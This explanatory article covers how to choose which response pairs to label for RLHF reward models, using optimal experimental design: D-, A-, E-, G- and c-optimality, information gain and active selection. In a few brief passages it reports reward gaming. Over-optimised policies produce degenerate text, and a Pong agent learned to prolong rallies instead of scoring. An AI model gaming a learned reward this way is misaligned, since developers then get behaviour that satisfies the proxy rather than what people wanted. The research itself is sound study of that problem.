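# Choosing Which Preferences to Collect: Reward Uncertainty, Policy Regret and Safety-Critical Errors

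## From preference labels to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it for tasks in which people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a formula for one, such as answering a question helpfully or making a simulated robot do a backflip. Each judgment costs money, whereas a computer can produce many candidate outputs cheaply, so developers have to choose which pairs people will judge. Statisticians have long studied this kind of problem as optimal experimental design, and researchers in robotics and language modelling have added their own selection rules. These rules often select different pairs, largely because they have different objectives.

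In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer usually has to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy

Suppose a user asks a language model why a loaf of bread came out flat. The developer has already trained the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and now samples two responses from it. One gives old yeast as the cause in a single sentence. The other lists several causes and explains how to test yeast in warm water. A labeller picks the second. The question put to the labeller is called a comparison, and the labeller's answer is its label. Labellers often answer on a scale from "A is much better"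 to "B is much better", but as Lambert notes, developers have commonly reduced the answer to a binary choice before training on it. The label records only which response the labeller thought was better, so the chosen response may still be incorrect.

From many such labels the developer fits a reward model, which turns a prompt q and a response y into a single number, the reward. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top. The lower layers turn the text into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(q, y), and the top layer takes a weighted sum of them:

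r(q, y) = θᵀφ(q, y)

The weights θ are the reward parameters. In practice, training usually also adjusts the lower layers, so the linear form is an approximation, but much of the theory of choosing comparisons depends on it.

The Bradley–Terry model connects rewards to labels. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Write x for the comparison vector, the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. Then

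p = σ(xᵀθ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The size of the true difference is the margin, and a pair with a small margin is a near tie. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo scores predicts how often one beats the other. To fit θ, the developer looks for the values that make the observed labels most probable. The developer can learn only reward differences from the labels, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to one prompt changes no p. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a constant does not change the best policy either.

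A policy is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and a language model is one. In the last stage the developer trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(q, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy assigns more probability to responses that the old one would rarely give. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the fitted reward is reliable only near the kind of response that labellers have judged. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used it for this kind of training, and Lambert describes it as the most popular safeguard in RLHF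 as of 2026. Policies that optimise a reward model too hard produce repetitive text, switch languages or fill their answers with special characters.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | q) = π_ref(y | q) exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z(q)

Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the better one at odds of about 2.7 to 1 when the penalty weight β is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. An error of 1 in the fitted reward therefore has a mild effect on the policy at β = 1 but can determine its behaviour at β = 0.1.

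Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same solution to skip a stage. Solving it for the reward gives r(q, y) = β log[π(y | q)/π_ref(y | q)] + β log Z(q). The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so the Z term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a Bradley–Terry probability written entirely in terms of the policy:

p = σ( β log[π(y₁ | q)/π_ref(y₁ | q)] − β log[π(y₂ | q)/π_ref(y₂ | q)] )

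The developer adjusts π to maximize the probability of the observed labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The choice of comparisons matters just as much as before, because the labels are still the only information about what people prefer.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, formalise the choice of which pairs to label. A common practice is to generate two responses per prompt and label the pair. Since generation is cheap, a developer could instead generate eight responses, which make 28 possible pairs, and pay for labels on only a few. A design specifies what share of the labelling budget each possible comparison gets. Han and colleagues judge a design by its policy regret, J(π*) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the trained policy, π* is the best one available, and J is computed from the true reward and includes the KL penalty.

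### How much one label reveals

Under the Bradley–Terry model a short calculation gives the information in one label. Let a = 1 if the labeller picks the first response and a = 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

ℓ(θ) = a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)

The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so the gradient of ℓ with respect to θ comes out as (a − p)x. A second differentiation gives −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Fisher information, the standard measure of how sharply data pin down a parameter, is the expected value of this second derivative with its sign reversed. The label a has dropped out, so taking the expectation changes nothing:

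I = p(1 − p)xxᵀ

The matrix xxᵀ determines the direction of the information: a label constrains θ only along x, not in directions orthogonal to it. The factor p(1 − p) determines the amount. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5, falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and is about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For a given x, a comparison that splits labellers evenly therefore provides about 25 times as much information as one they would decide the same way 99 times in 100.

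A label gives the most information about the reward difference when the two responses are evenly matched, even though such labels are also the noisiest. The variance of the label is p(1 − p), but the sensitivity of p to a change in the reward difference is also p(1 − p). Information is sensitivity squared divided by variance, which leaves one factor of p(1 − p). When one response is almost certain to be preferred, θ could change a good deal and labellers would still give the same answer.

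The qualifier "for a given x" matters because the information a label provides also depends on the length of x. Suppose there are two features, thoroughness and brevity, each with a true weight of 1. Two nearly identical responses with x = (0.1, 0) are almost tied, but x is so short that the label provides almost no information (a total of 0.0025, adding up the diagonal of the matrix). Comparing a thorough, long-winded response with a terse, shallow one gives x = (2, −2), which is an exact tie with a long x, and the total is 2. When one response is better on both features, with x = (2, 2), the margin is 4 and the total is only 0.14. However, the tied pair only provides information about how the two weights compare. Estimating how large they are together requires pairs in which one response is better, and the ideal pair for that purpose is one that labellers decide the same way about 92% of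 the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, therefore recommends pairs with a large contrast in features and a probability not too close to 0 or 1.

The value of a new label also depends on what is already known. If earlier labels have established that two responses are equally good, another label on the same pair is a coin toss that adds no information. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives a formula for this. If the covariance matrix Σ represents the current uncertainty about θ, one new label raises the log-determinant of the information matrix by log(1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx). The term xᵀΣx is the remaining uncertainty about the reward difference. When it is zero, the label adds nothing, even when p = 1/2.

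Information from separate labels adds up. If a design gives the share dᵢ of the budget to comparison i, the information matrix per label is

M = Σᵢ dᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ

Here Σᵢ is an ordinary sum. After n labels, the inverse of nM approximates the covariance of the error in the fitted θ. The classical optimality criteria, such as D-optimality and A-optimality, each summarize M as a single number. They all depend on θ through the pᵢ, but θ is what the labels are collected to estimate. A designer therefore has to start from a guess, or collect labels in rounds and revise.

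### Three things a developer might want

One possible goal is to estimate θ accurately. This makes sense for someone who wants to measure preferences for their own sake, or who plans to train many different policies on one reward model. More often, the reward model is only a means to train a policy, and the goal is small policy regret. *Action*, a Stanford textbook chapter, describes this as the contrast between uncertainty to reduce and uncertainty to manage. A developer's main goal may also be to avoid safety-critical errors, which are reward errors, often on rare inputs, that lead to extremely harmful behaviour.

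A cook is making one dinner for a new guest and can first ask a few questions of the form "would you rather have this or that?" To learn the guest's tastes as precisely as possible, the cook should ask about a wide range of foods, including ones the cook would never serve, such as liver and bitter greens. To serve a good dinner, the cook should ask about the two dishes most likely to win, say risotto and salmon, but only if the guest might like one much more than the other, since otherwise a wrong choice would make little difference. To avoid disaster, the cook should ask whether the guest would rather have the sauce with or without peanuts. Most guests won't mind either way, so the answer usually reveals little about their tastes and doesn't change the menu, but for a guest with a peanut allergy this question matters more than any other.

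In principle, regret already includes the harm from an allergic reaction, so a cook who correctly judged how likely and how serious the reaction was would ask about peanuts. Reducing regret and avoiding safety-critical errors become different goals when the cook doesn't consider that the guest might have allergies, or judges a menu by how much the average guest would like it.

The first two goals can diverge even without rare disasters. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model that accurate can still produce a policy with large regret. The main cause is that training moves the policy towards responses that were scarce in the data. This is a problem of coverage, the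 degree to which the collected comparisons represent what the trained policy will produce. Similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. With enough labels, a developer could therefore get a good policy by pursuing accuracy, but on a limited budget, improving accuracy may not improve the policy.

### The 2017 experiments

The problem took its modern form at OpenAI and DeepMind, where Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. With 700 human labels, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 labels,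 were more uneven. New labels collected throughout training corrected the reward model as the agent's behaviour changed, and there was no KL penalty. Labels were cheap by present standards. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

To choose the comparisons, they trained three reward predictors, each on a different random resample of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each predictor forecast the winner of every pair, and sent people the pairs on which the forecasts varied most. They used this variation as a rough proxy for the remaining uncertainty about the reward difference.

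They then tested this rule by replacing it with random choice, over five runs per robotics task and three per game. They called the rule "a crude approximation" and reported that on some tasks "it actually impairs performance". Ideally, they wrote, one would choose by "the expected value of information of the query", meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the final decision. They left that to future work.

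The labels in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human mistakes on hard pairs cannot explain the harm. The test measured the policy by the true reward the agent earned, so it does not show whether disagreement sampling produced a worse reward model, or a better one whose improvements did not change the agent's behavior.

A companion test shows how much coverage matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

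The follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), dropped the selection rule and picked clips uniformly at random, because the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on random sampling and had slowed down updates to the reward model. A year later, Clarke investigated the cause in an Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019). Possible causes included large batches, in which many of the chosen pairs could provide the same information, and a candidate pool too small to contain rare but informative behaviour. In experiments on a pole-balancing task and small grid worlds, Clarke found that the advantage of active selection over random choice depended on two properties of the task: how many labels a good reward model needs, and how often the agent does something informative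 enough to be worth asking about.

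## What D-, A-, E-, G- and c-optimality each minimise

Christiano and colleagues used the disagreement among three reward predictors as a rough stand-in for uncertainty about the reward. Statisticians have more exact measures, which they compute from the information matrix M. After n labels, the error in the fitted θ has a covariance of about M⁻¹/n, so the true θ very probably lies inside an ellipsoid centred on the estimate θ̂:

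(θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ) ≤ constant/n

The axes of this confidence ellipsoid point along the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvalue measures the information along one axis, and the length of that axis is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue. The ellipsoid is therefore shortest in the directions where the labels provide the most information.

The developer needs a criterion because the ellipsoid from one design rarely fits inside the ellipsoids from all other designs. A label used to shorten one axis can't be used to shorten another. Sagnol (2014), in *Information Criteria and confidence ellipsoids*, explains that matrices have only a partial order, so for many pairs of designs, neither M is larger than the other in every direction. The developer therefore has to reduce the matrix to a single number, and D-, A-, E-, G- and c-optimality are five ways of doing this.

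A small example separates them. Take a reward with two features, thoroughness and warmth of tone, and two types of comparison. In a thoroughness comparison the responses differ by one unit of thoroughness and match in tone, so x = (1, 0). In a tone comparison they match in thoroughness and differ by only a third of a unit in tone, because the model's responses all sound much alike. Here x = (0, 1/3). The developer gives a share λ of the budget to thoroughness comparisons and the rest to tone comparisons. To keep the arithmetic simple, drop the factor p(1 − p), which amounts to assuming that every label is equally noisy. Then

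M = diag(λ, (1 − λ)/9)

M⁻¹ = diag(1/λ, 9/(1 − λ))

The diagonal entries of M⁻¹, divided by n, are the variances of the two fitted weights. With equal shares, the variance of the tone weight is nine times that of the thoroughness weight, because information grows with the square of the length of x.

### Volume, total variance and the longest axis

D-optimality minimises the determinant of M⁻¹, or equivalently maximises the determinant of M. Bogacka (2010), in *Design of Experiments for Non-Linear Models*, credits the criterion to Wald in 1943. The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det M⁻¹, so a D-optimal design minimises that volume. In the example, the determinant is 9/(λ(1 − λ)), which is smallest at λ = 1/2, where it equals 36. Because the 9 is a constant multiplier, the tone comparisons get half the labels however weak they are.

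The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so halving the variance along any axis of the ellipsoid improves the criterion by the same amount, whether the variance falls from 18 to 9 or from 0.02 to 0.01. D-optimality depends on the ellipsoid's volume but not its shape, and a long, thin ellipsoid can have the same volume as a sphere. In the example, the D-optimal design leaves a variance of 2 for thoroughness and 18 for tone.

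D-optimal designs also tend to repeat a few comparisons many times. Chaloner and Verdinelli report in *Bayesian Experimental Design* that, with a linear model, these designs typically use only as many distinct points as there are parameters. Such designs are easy to find but leave no way to check the model afterwards. A developer who buys labels on d comparisons to fit d weights can always find weights that match the observed preference rates, as long as no pair gets a unanimous verdict. The data therefore cannot show whether the true reward is linear in the features.

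A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, which is the sum of the variances of the weights. In the example, this sum is 1/λ + 9/(1 − λ). It is smallest when the shares are proportional to the square roots of the numerators, 1 and 3, which gives λ = 1/4 and a trace of 16. Geometrically, the trace is the sum of the squared half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Sagnol also describes the A-optimal design as the one that minimises the diagonal of the box enclosing the ellipsoid.

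The trace sums only the diagonal entries of M⁻¹, so it omits correlations between errors in different weights. Suppose the labels determine the sum of two weights well but not how it divides between them. The errors then cancel in a response with equal amounts of both features but add up in a comparison that trades one feature for the other. The trace is the same in either case. Chaloner and Verdinelli therefore define A-optimality more broadly as minimising the trace of B times M⁻¹, where the weight matrix B represents how much each error matters. When B measures the policy regret each error causes, this becomes the policy-weighted criterion.

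They also describe an experiment comparing several new treatments with a standard control, in which D- and A-optimality lead to very different allocations. D-optimality divides the observations equally among all the treatments, including the control. A-optimality applied to the differences gives the control more, because every difference depends on the control's measurement. With nine new treatments, the control gets a quarter of the observations under A-optimality, three times as many as each new treatment, compared with a tenth under D-optimality.

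E-optimality minimises the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹, and thereby the longest axis of the ellipsoid. Equivalently, it minimises the variance of the worst-estimated combination cᵀθ among all vectors c of length 1. In the example, the larger of 1/λ and 9/(1 − λ) is smallest when the two are equal, at λ = 1/10, where both variances are 10. Compared with the D-optimal design, this lowers the variance on tone from 18 to 10 but raises the variance on thoroughness from 2 to 10.

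| Design | Share of thoroughness comparisons | Determinant of covariance | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 1/2 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| A-optimal | 1/4 | 48 | 16 | 12 |
| E-optimal | 1/10 | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The D-optimal design has variances of 2 and 18 and the E-optimal design has variances of 10 and 10, so both happen to have a trace of 20.

Whether the worst direction deserves so many labels depends on which policies training might produce. Long answers are usually also thorough, so ordinary comparisons reveal little about which property labellers reward. The ellipsoid is therefore long in the direction that trades length against thoroughness, and E-optimality assigns most labels to the few pairs that separate them. Those labels are useful if training might push the policy towards long, shallow answers, but wasted if no policy under consideration would separate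 the two features. The largest eigenvalue doesn't show which case applies.

The statistician Jack Kiefer placed D-, A- and E-optimality on a single scale. Each maximises a kind of mean of the eigenvalues of M: the geometric mean for D, the harmonic mean for A and the minimum for E. In the formula

Φₚ(M) = (average of the eigenvalues raised to the power p)^(1/p)

these correspond to p = 0 (as a limit), p = −1 and p = −∞. Lower values of p put more emphasis on the least-known direction. At p = −2, for instance, thoroughness comparisons get about 19% of the labels, between the 25% of the A-optimal design and the 10% of the E-optimal one.

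At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and maximising it means maximising the trace of M. *Optimal Design of Experiments* (Pukelsheim, 2006) treats this rule alongside the others as T-optimality. The trace of M is the total information of the individual labels. A thoroughness comparison adds 1 to that total and a tone comparison adds 1/9, so the rule assigns every label to thoroughness and leaves the tone weight completely unknown. A developer who ranks candidate pairs individually by total information, ignoring what the other labels already cover, makes the same mistake.

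### What happens when the units change

Suppose an engineer now measures tone in units a third as large. The tone comparison becomes x = (0, 1) and the tone weight falls to a third of its former value, so the reward of every response is unchanged. But M is now diag(λ, 1 − λ), and the D-, A- and E-optimal designs all have λ = 1/2. If the engineer then makes the units ten times smaller, so that x = (0, 10), the A-optimal share of thoroughness comparisons rises to 91% and the E-optimal share to 99%, while the D-optimal share stays at 1/2.

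Replacing every feature vector φ by Sφ, for some invertible matrix S, turns M into SMSᵀ, whose determinant is det(S)² times the old one. Since that factor is the same for every design, the ranking of designs by determinant does not change. Rankings by the trace or the largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ also stay the same if S is a rotation or multiplies all features by one common factor, but they can change if S stretches some features more than others.

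mogp-emulator's *Alternatives*, a page of software documentation, accordingly recommends the trace for parameters that have clear meanings. A pharmacologist who estimates two rate constants in the same units may well care about the sum of their variances. The coordinates of a neural network's last layer have no such units. A developer can standardise them, for example by dividing each feature by its standard deviation across responses. The A- and E-optimal designs then still depend on the units, but at least the developer has chosen them openly.

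Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefer D- to A-optimality for reward learning. They argue that poor information in any direction of θ may lead to wrong rankings, so labels should spread across all directions. The two-comparison example counts against this argument, since the D-optimal design leaves the worst-known direction with a variance of 18, compared with 12 for the A-optimal design. The better reason to prefer D-optimality is that rescaling the features doesn't change which design is D-optimal. Liu and colleagues take their features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and it would be odd for the choice of labels to depend on how that network happened to scale its internal variables.

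### G-optimality and the equivalence theorem

A developer rarely needs the weights themselves. The usual need is to predict which of two responses has the higher reward, and the variance of a predicted reward difference is xᵀM⁻¹x (divided, as before, by n). G-optimality minimises the largest such variance over a set X of comparison vectors:

minimise, over designs, the maximum over x in X of xᵀM⁻¹x

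In the example, the prediction variance is 1/λ for a thoroughness comparison and (1/3)² × 9/(1 − λ) = 1/(1 − λ) for a tone comparison. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 1/2, where both equal 2. Under the E-optimal design, the variance for a thoroughness comparison would be 10. E- and G-optimality both minimise a worst-case variance, but they give very different shares here because E-optimality uses the variance for a full unit of tone, while the responses in X differ in tone by at most a third of a unit.

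The G-optimal share is also the D-optimal share, which is no accident. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that for a model with k parameters three statements about a design are equivalent:

- the design maximises det M;
- the design minimises the largest prediction variance over X;
- the largest prediction variance over X equals k.

The core of the proof uses the average prediction variance over the comparisons in a design, with each comparison weighted by its share dᵢ. This average is Σᵢ dᵢxᵢᵀM⁻¹xᵢ = trace(M⁻¹M) = k for every design. A maximum cannot be lower than an average, so no design can bring the largest prediction variance below k. Moving a tiny share of a D-optimal design's budget to some comparison x changes log det M at the rate xᵀM⁻¹x − k. The determinant is at its maximum, so this rate cannot be positive, and xᵀM⁻¹x is at most k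 for every x in X. The D-optimal design therefore reaches the lower bound. The converse holds because log det M is a concave function of the design, so a design that no small shift of budget can improve is D-optimal.

This lets us test whether a design is D-optimal by computing xᵀM⁻¹x for each available pair, without comparing the design with every alternative. If any value exceeds k, the design is not D-optimal, and that pair is a good candidate for more labels. In the A-optimal design above, the prediction variance for thoroughness comparisons is 4, which is more than k = 2, so moving labels from tone to thoroughness would raise the determinant.

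*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to questions in which a person ranks or scores a whole list of answers. The minimum is again the number of parameters, d, and some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 distinct lists, however many are available. The paper also shows that uniform random sampling can give a worse error bound. In its example, people score the answers to L questions, and only one question provides information about a certain feature. Under uniform sampling, that question comes up in one round out of L on average, and the bound on the largest prediction error is proportional to dL/n. With the optimal design, it is proportional to d²/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so adding more uninformative questions to the pool does no harm.

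The theorem has three conditions, and preference learning can break each of them.

Poor coverage can make D- and G-optimality disagree, because they are guaranteed to agree only when the comparisons whose rewards the developer wants to predict are the same as those available for labelling. Suppose training produces a policy that writes more warmly than the reference policy, so the developer must predict the reward difference for x = (1, 1), a pair that nobody could show labellers earlier. Its prediction variance is 1/λ + 9/(1 − λ), which reaches its minimum of 16 at λ = 1/4, whereas the D-optimal design gives 20.

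The theorem also requires the noise to have the same variance for every comparison and to be uncorrelated between labels. Bradley–Terry labels break the equal-variance condition because their variance, p(1 − p), differs from pair to pair. For a fixed θ, the theorem still applies if each x is multiplied by the square root of p(1 − p). The D-optimal design then minimises the maximum of p(1 − p)xᵀM⁻¹x. Under the same maximum, the variance xᵀM⁻¹x can be over five times as large for a pair that labellers decide the same way 95% of the time as for an evenly matched pair.

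Finally, the design must be continuous, meaning that it can assign any share of the labels to a pair, even if that works out to 12.4 labels. Kiefer and Wolfowitz note that when labels must be whole numbers, the D- and G-optimal designs can differ from each other, and both depend on the total. Rounding a continuous design worsens it by a factor of only about 1 + c/n, but the constant c depends on how many distinct comparisons the design uses. Mukherjee and colleagues round every allocation up, which adds at most d(d + 1)/2 labels. That is 55 labels for 10 features, but about 8.4 million for a language model whose last layer has 4,096 features. With that many features, even making M invertible requires at least 4,096 different comparisons. The continuous theory fits a small set of features, or a compressed version of a large one, much better than a full hidden layer with a few thousand labels.

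### c-optimality and Elfving's picture

Sometimes a single quantity matters. If the developer has narrowed the choice to two responses, with feature difference c, only the sign of cᵀθ remains to be settled. c-optimality minimises the variance of the estimate of that one contrast:

minimise, over designs, cᵀM⁻¹c

The c-optimality criterion is a special case of the broader form of A-optimality, with B = ccᵀ. For the thoroughness weight alone, c = (1, 0), the variance is 1/λ, so the best design has λ = 1 and puts all labels on thoroughness comparisons. The variance is then 1, half that of the D-optimal design for the same weight, but the developer learns nothing about tone. The matrix M is no longer invertible, so the formula needs a generalised inverse, and the confidence ellipsoid becomes an infinite strip.

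For less obvious cases, Elfving's *Optimum Allocation in Linear Regression Theory* (1952) gives a geometric method. The Elfving set is the smallest convex region containing every available comparison vector x and its mirror image −x, which is included because swapping the two responses in a comparison changes nothing of substance. A ray from the origin in the direction c leaves this set at a point tc. That point is a weighted average of points at the corners of the boundary, and the weights are the c-optimal shares of the budget for the corresponding comparisons. The smallest achievable variance is 1/t².

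For thoroughness and tone, the Elfving set is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1/3). The ray in the direction (1, 0) leaves it at a corner, so all the labels go to thoroughness comparisons. The ray in the direction (1, 1) leaves it at (1/4, 1/4), which is 1/4 × (1, 0) + 3/4 × (0, 1/3), so a quarter of the labels go to thoroughness and three quarters to tone. Since t = 1/4, the variance is 16, which matches the calculation for the unlabelled pair above.

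An exercise in Sagnol's (2014) lecture notes, *c−optimality, Elfving's theorem*, asks for the best way to estimate the first weight from three possible measurements, with vectors (1, 0), (4, 1) and (4, 2). Measuring the weight directly with (1, 0) gives a variance of 1. But the ray in the direction (1, 0) leaves the Elfving set at (4/3, 0), on the edge between (4, 1) and (−4, −2), so the optimal design assigns two thirds of the budget to (4, 1) and one third to (4, 2). This reduces the variance to 9/16. Twice the reward difference on (4, 1) minus the one on (4, 2) equals four times the first weight, so the second weight cancels, and the longer vectors make up for the noise added by combining two measurements. A developer who wants to isolate one feature may therefore do better with pairs that differ in several.

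For two parameters, Elfving showed that estimating one contrast never requires more than two kinds of observation, and estimating both parameters requires two or three. With more parameters and a finite list of candidate pairs, finding a c-optimal design is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. In preference learning, the hard part is knowing c, because which two responses will be in contention depends on the reward, which is still unknown when the developer collects labels. The design reduces uncertainty outside the chosen contrast little or not at all, so a wrong guess about c can leave the developer with no information about the contrast that turns out to matter.

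### Logistic labels and the need for a guess

So far we have assumed that all labels are equally noisy. If we restore the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to M, the best design depends on θ, which is unknown.

The simplest case has one feature with weight θ, and the developer can choose the size x of the feature difference between the two responses. The information from each label, p(1 − p)x², is largest at a margin θx of about 2.4, which corresponds to the 92% agreement mentioned earlier, so the best x is about 2.4/θ. A developer who guesses that θ = 1 will choose x = 2.4. If θ is actually 3, the margin is 7.2, almost every label comes out the same way, and each provides only 9% as much information as the best choice would. If θ is actually 1/3, the margin is 0.8 and each label provides 31% as much. For the same proportional error in the guess, pairs that are too easy lose more information than pairs that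 are too close.

The same effect shifts the shares in the two-feature example. Suppose labellers don't care about tone and the thoroughness weight is 3, so they pick the more thorough response 95% of the time. Each thoroughness label then carries less than a fifth of the information it would if labellers were evenly split. The A-optimal share for thoroughness rises from 25% to 44%, and the E-optimal share from 10% to 38%. The D-optimal share stays at 50%, because with two independent comparisons the noise factors only multiply the determinant by a constant. With more candidate comparisons, the D-optimal design also depends on θ, because θ affects which comparisons it selects.

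The oldest solution is local optimality, which Chaloner and Verdinelli trace to Herman Chernoff in 1953. The experimenter picks a best guess θ₀, computes M as if it were correct and optimises the chosen criterion. Chaloner and Verdinelli regard this as a very crude approximation. A more careful method is to average the criterion, for instance log det M, over a prior distribution that expresses how uncertain the guess is. When the prior is narrow, the design is almost the same as the locally optimal one. As the prior widens, the design includes more distinct points than there are parameters, so the experimenter can also use the data to detect a wrong model.

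A useful prior can come from earlier experiments of the same kind. Chaloner and Verdinelli discuss a University of Minnesota laboratory that ran 54 similar experiments on the potency of batches of a drug, usually with six equally spaced doses and ten mice at each. The staff chose the doses for convenience and fitted a logistic curve to the deaths to find the dose that kills half the animals, which corresponds to a tied comparison. An experimenter can use the 54 estimates to judge where the next batch's value is likely to fall and choose its doses accordingly. A developer can use the reward model from a previous training run in much the same way, as long as the new labellers and prompts resemble the old ones.

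A developer can also update the guess during collection. Liu and colleagues refit θ after every label, recompute M with the new estimate and select the comparison that most increases its determinant. They prove that as the number of labels grows, the accuracy of the final estimate approaches what the D-optimal design for the true θ would give. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features, so it applies most directly to training only the last layer of a reward model.

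Several other methods, including that of Mukherjee and colleagues, leave the factor p(1 − p) out of the design. Liu and colleagues object that such designs are not guaranteed to be optimal. The omission changes little when the candidates are samples of similar quality, because the factor only falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.20 at a margin of 1. At a margin of 3 the factor is 0.045, and a design without it will overvalue such a pair more than fivefold. Leaving the factor out lets the developer compute the whole design before the first label arrives and send out all the comparisons in one batch.

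### Expected information gain

In the Bayesian framework that Dennis Lindley set out and Chaloner and Verdinelli adopt, the experimenter specifies a utility function, which scores each outcome according to the purpose of the experiment, and chooses the design with the highest expected utility. Several of the classical criteria follow from particular utility functions. If the loss is the squared error in estimating θ, the result is A-optimality, or c-optimality when only one contrast matters. Chaloner and Verdinelli find no utility function that leads to E-optimality or G-optimality.

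D-optimality follows from a utility that measures knowledge itself. The information gained from an experiment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs about θ after the data (the posterior) and those before (the prior). Averaged over the answers that might come back, this equals the expected fall in entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. For a normal distribution, entropy is half the log-determinant of the covariance plus a constant. If R is the precision matrix of the prior (the inverse of its covariance) and the noise is normal with variance 1, the expected gain from n observations is therefore

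½ log det(nM + R) − ½ log det R

Only the first term depends on the design, so maximising expected information gain means maximising det(nM + R), which is Bayesian D-optimality. The prior acts like a set of labels that the developer already has. When the budget is large, nM is much larger than R, so the design approaches the ordinary D-optimal one. Like D-optimality, information gain does not depend on the units of the features, provided the prior changes with them.

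With a small budget, the prior can matter a lot. Suppose each weight in the thoroughness and tone example has a prior variance of 1, so that R is the identity matrix. The best share of labels for thoroughness is then 1/2 + 4/n, capped at 1. With 100 labels this is 54%, close to the D-optimal half. With 20 labels it is 70%, and with 8 or fewer every label goes to thoroughness. The first thoroughness label cuts the variance of its weight from 1 to 0.5, while the first tone label cuts the variance of the tone weight only from 1 to 0.9. Tone labels become worth collecting only once repeated thoroughness labels have reduced the benefit of the next one to the same level. Ordinary D-optimality has no prior and treats both weights as completely unknown at the start, so it gives tone half the labels even though each one is less informative.

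For Bradley–Terry labels, the expected information gain has no simple formula, and the log-determinant only approximates it. The approximation assumes that the posterior is roughly normal and requires a guess or an average for θ inside M. Greedy methods, such as the one in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), choose each comparison to maximise the increase in a version of this log-determinant that omits the label noise. Calculating the gain more exactly can take a lot of computation. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) reviews the numerical methods that have made it feasible for more complex models.

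Approximating the expected information gain more accurately does not change what it measures. Halving the variance of the tone weight raises it as much as halving the variance of the thoroughness weight, even if every response the trained policy might give has the same tone.

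## Algorithms that pick comparisons by reward uncertainty

A criterion such as D-optimality only ranks designs. To spend a budget, a developer also needs a procedure that turns a pool of unlabelled pairs into a list of questions for labellers. Most published algorithms follow roughly the same steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, run them through a pretrained language model to get feature vectors, and subtract to get a comparison vector x for every pair that shares a prompt.
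2. Compute the information matrix from the labels collected so far. At the start there are none, so add a small multiple of the identity matrix, λI, to make the matrix invertible.
3. Score each pair by how much its label would improve the criterion.
4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to labellers as a batch.
5. Refit θ to all the labels, recompute the matrix and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

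The pool is usually far larger than the budget. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier et al., 2024) describes typical datasets as having 1,000 to 100,000 prompts, with up to a few dozen responses each. Even 10,000 prompts with 12 responses each give 660,000 pairs, so scoring each pair has to take little compute.

### Greedy selection and Frank–Wolfe steps

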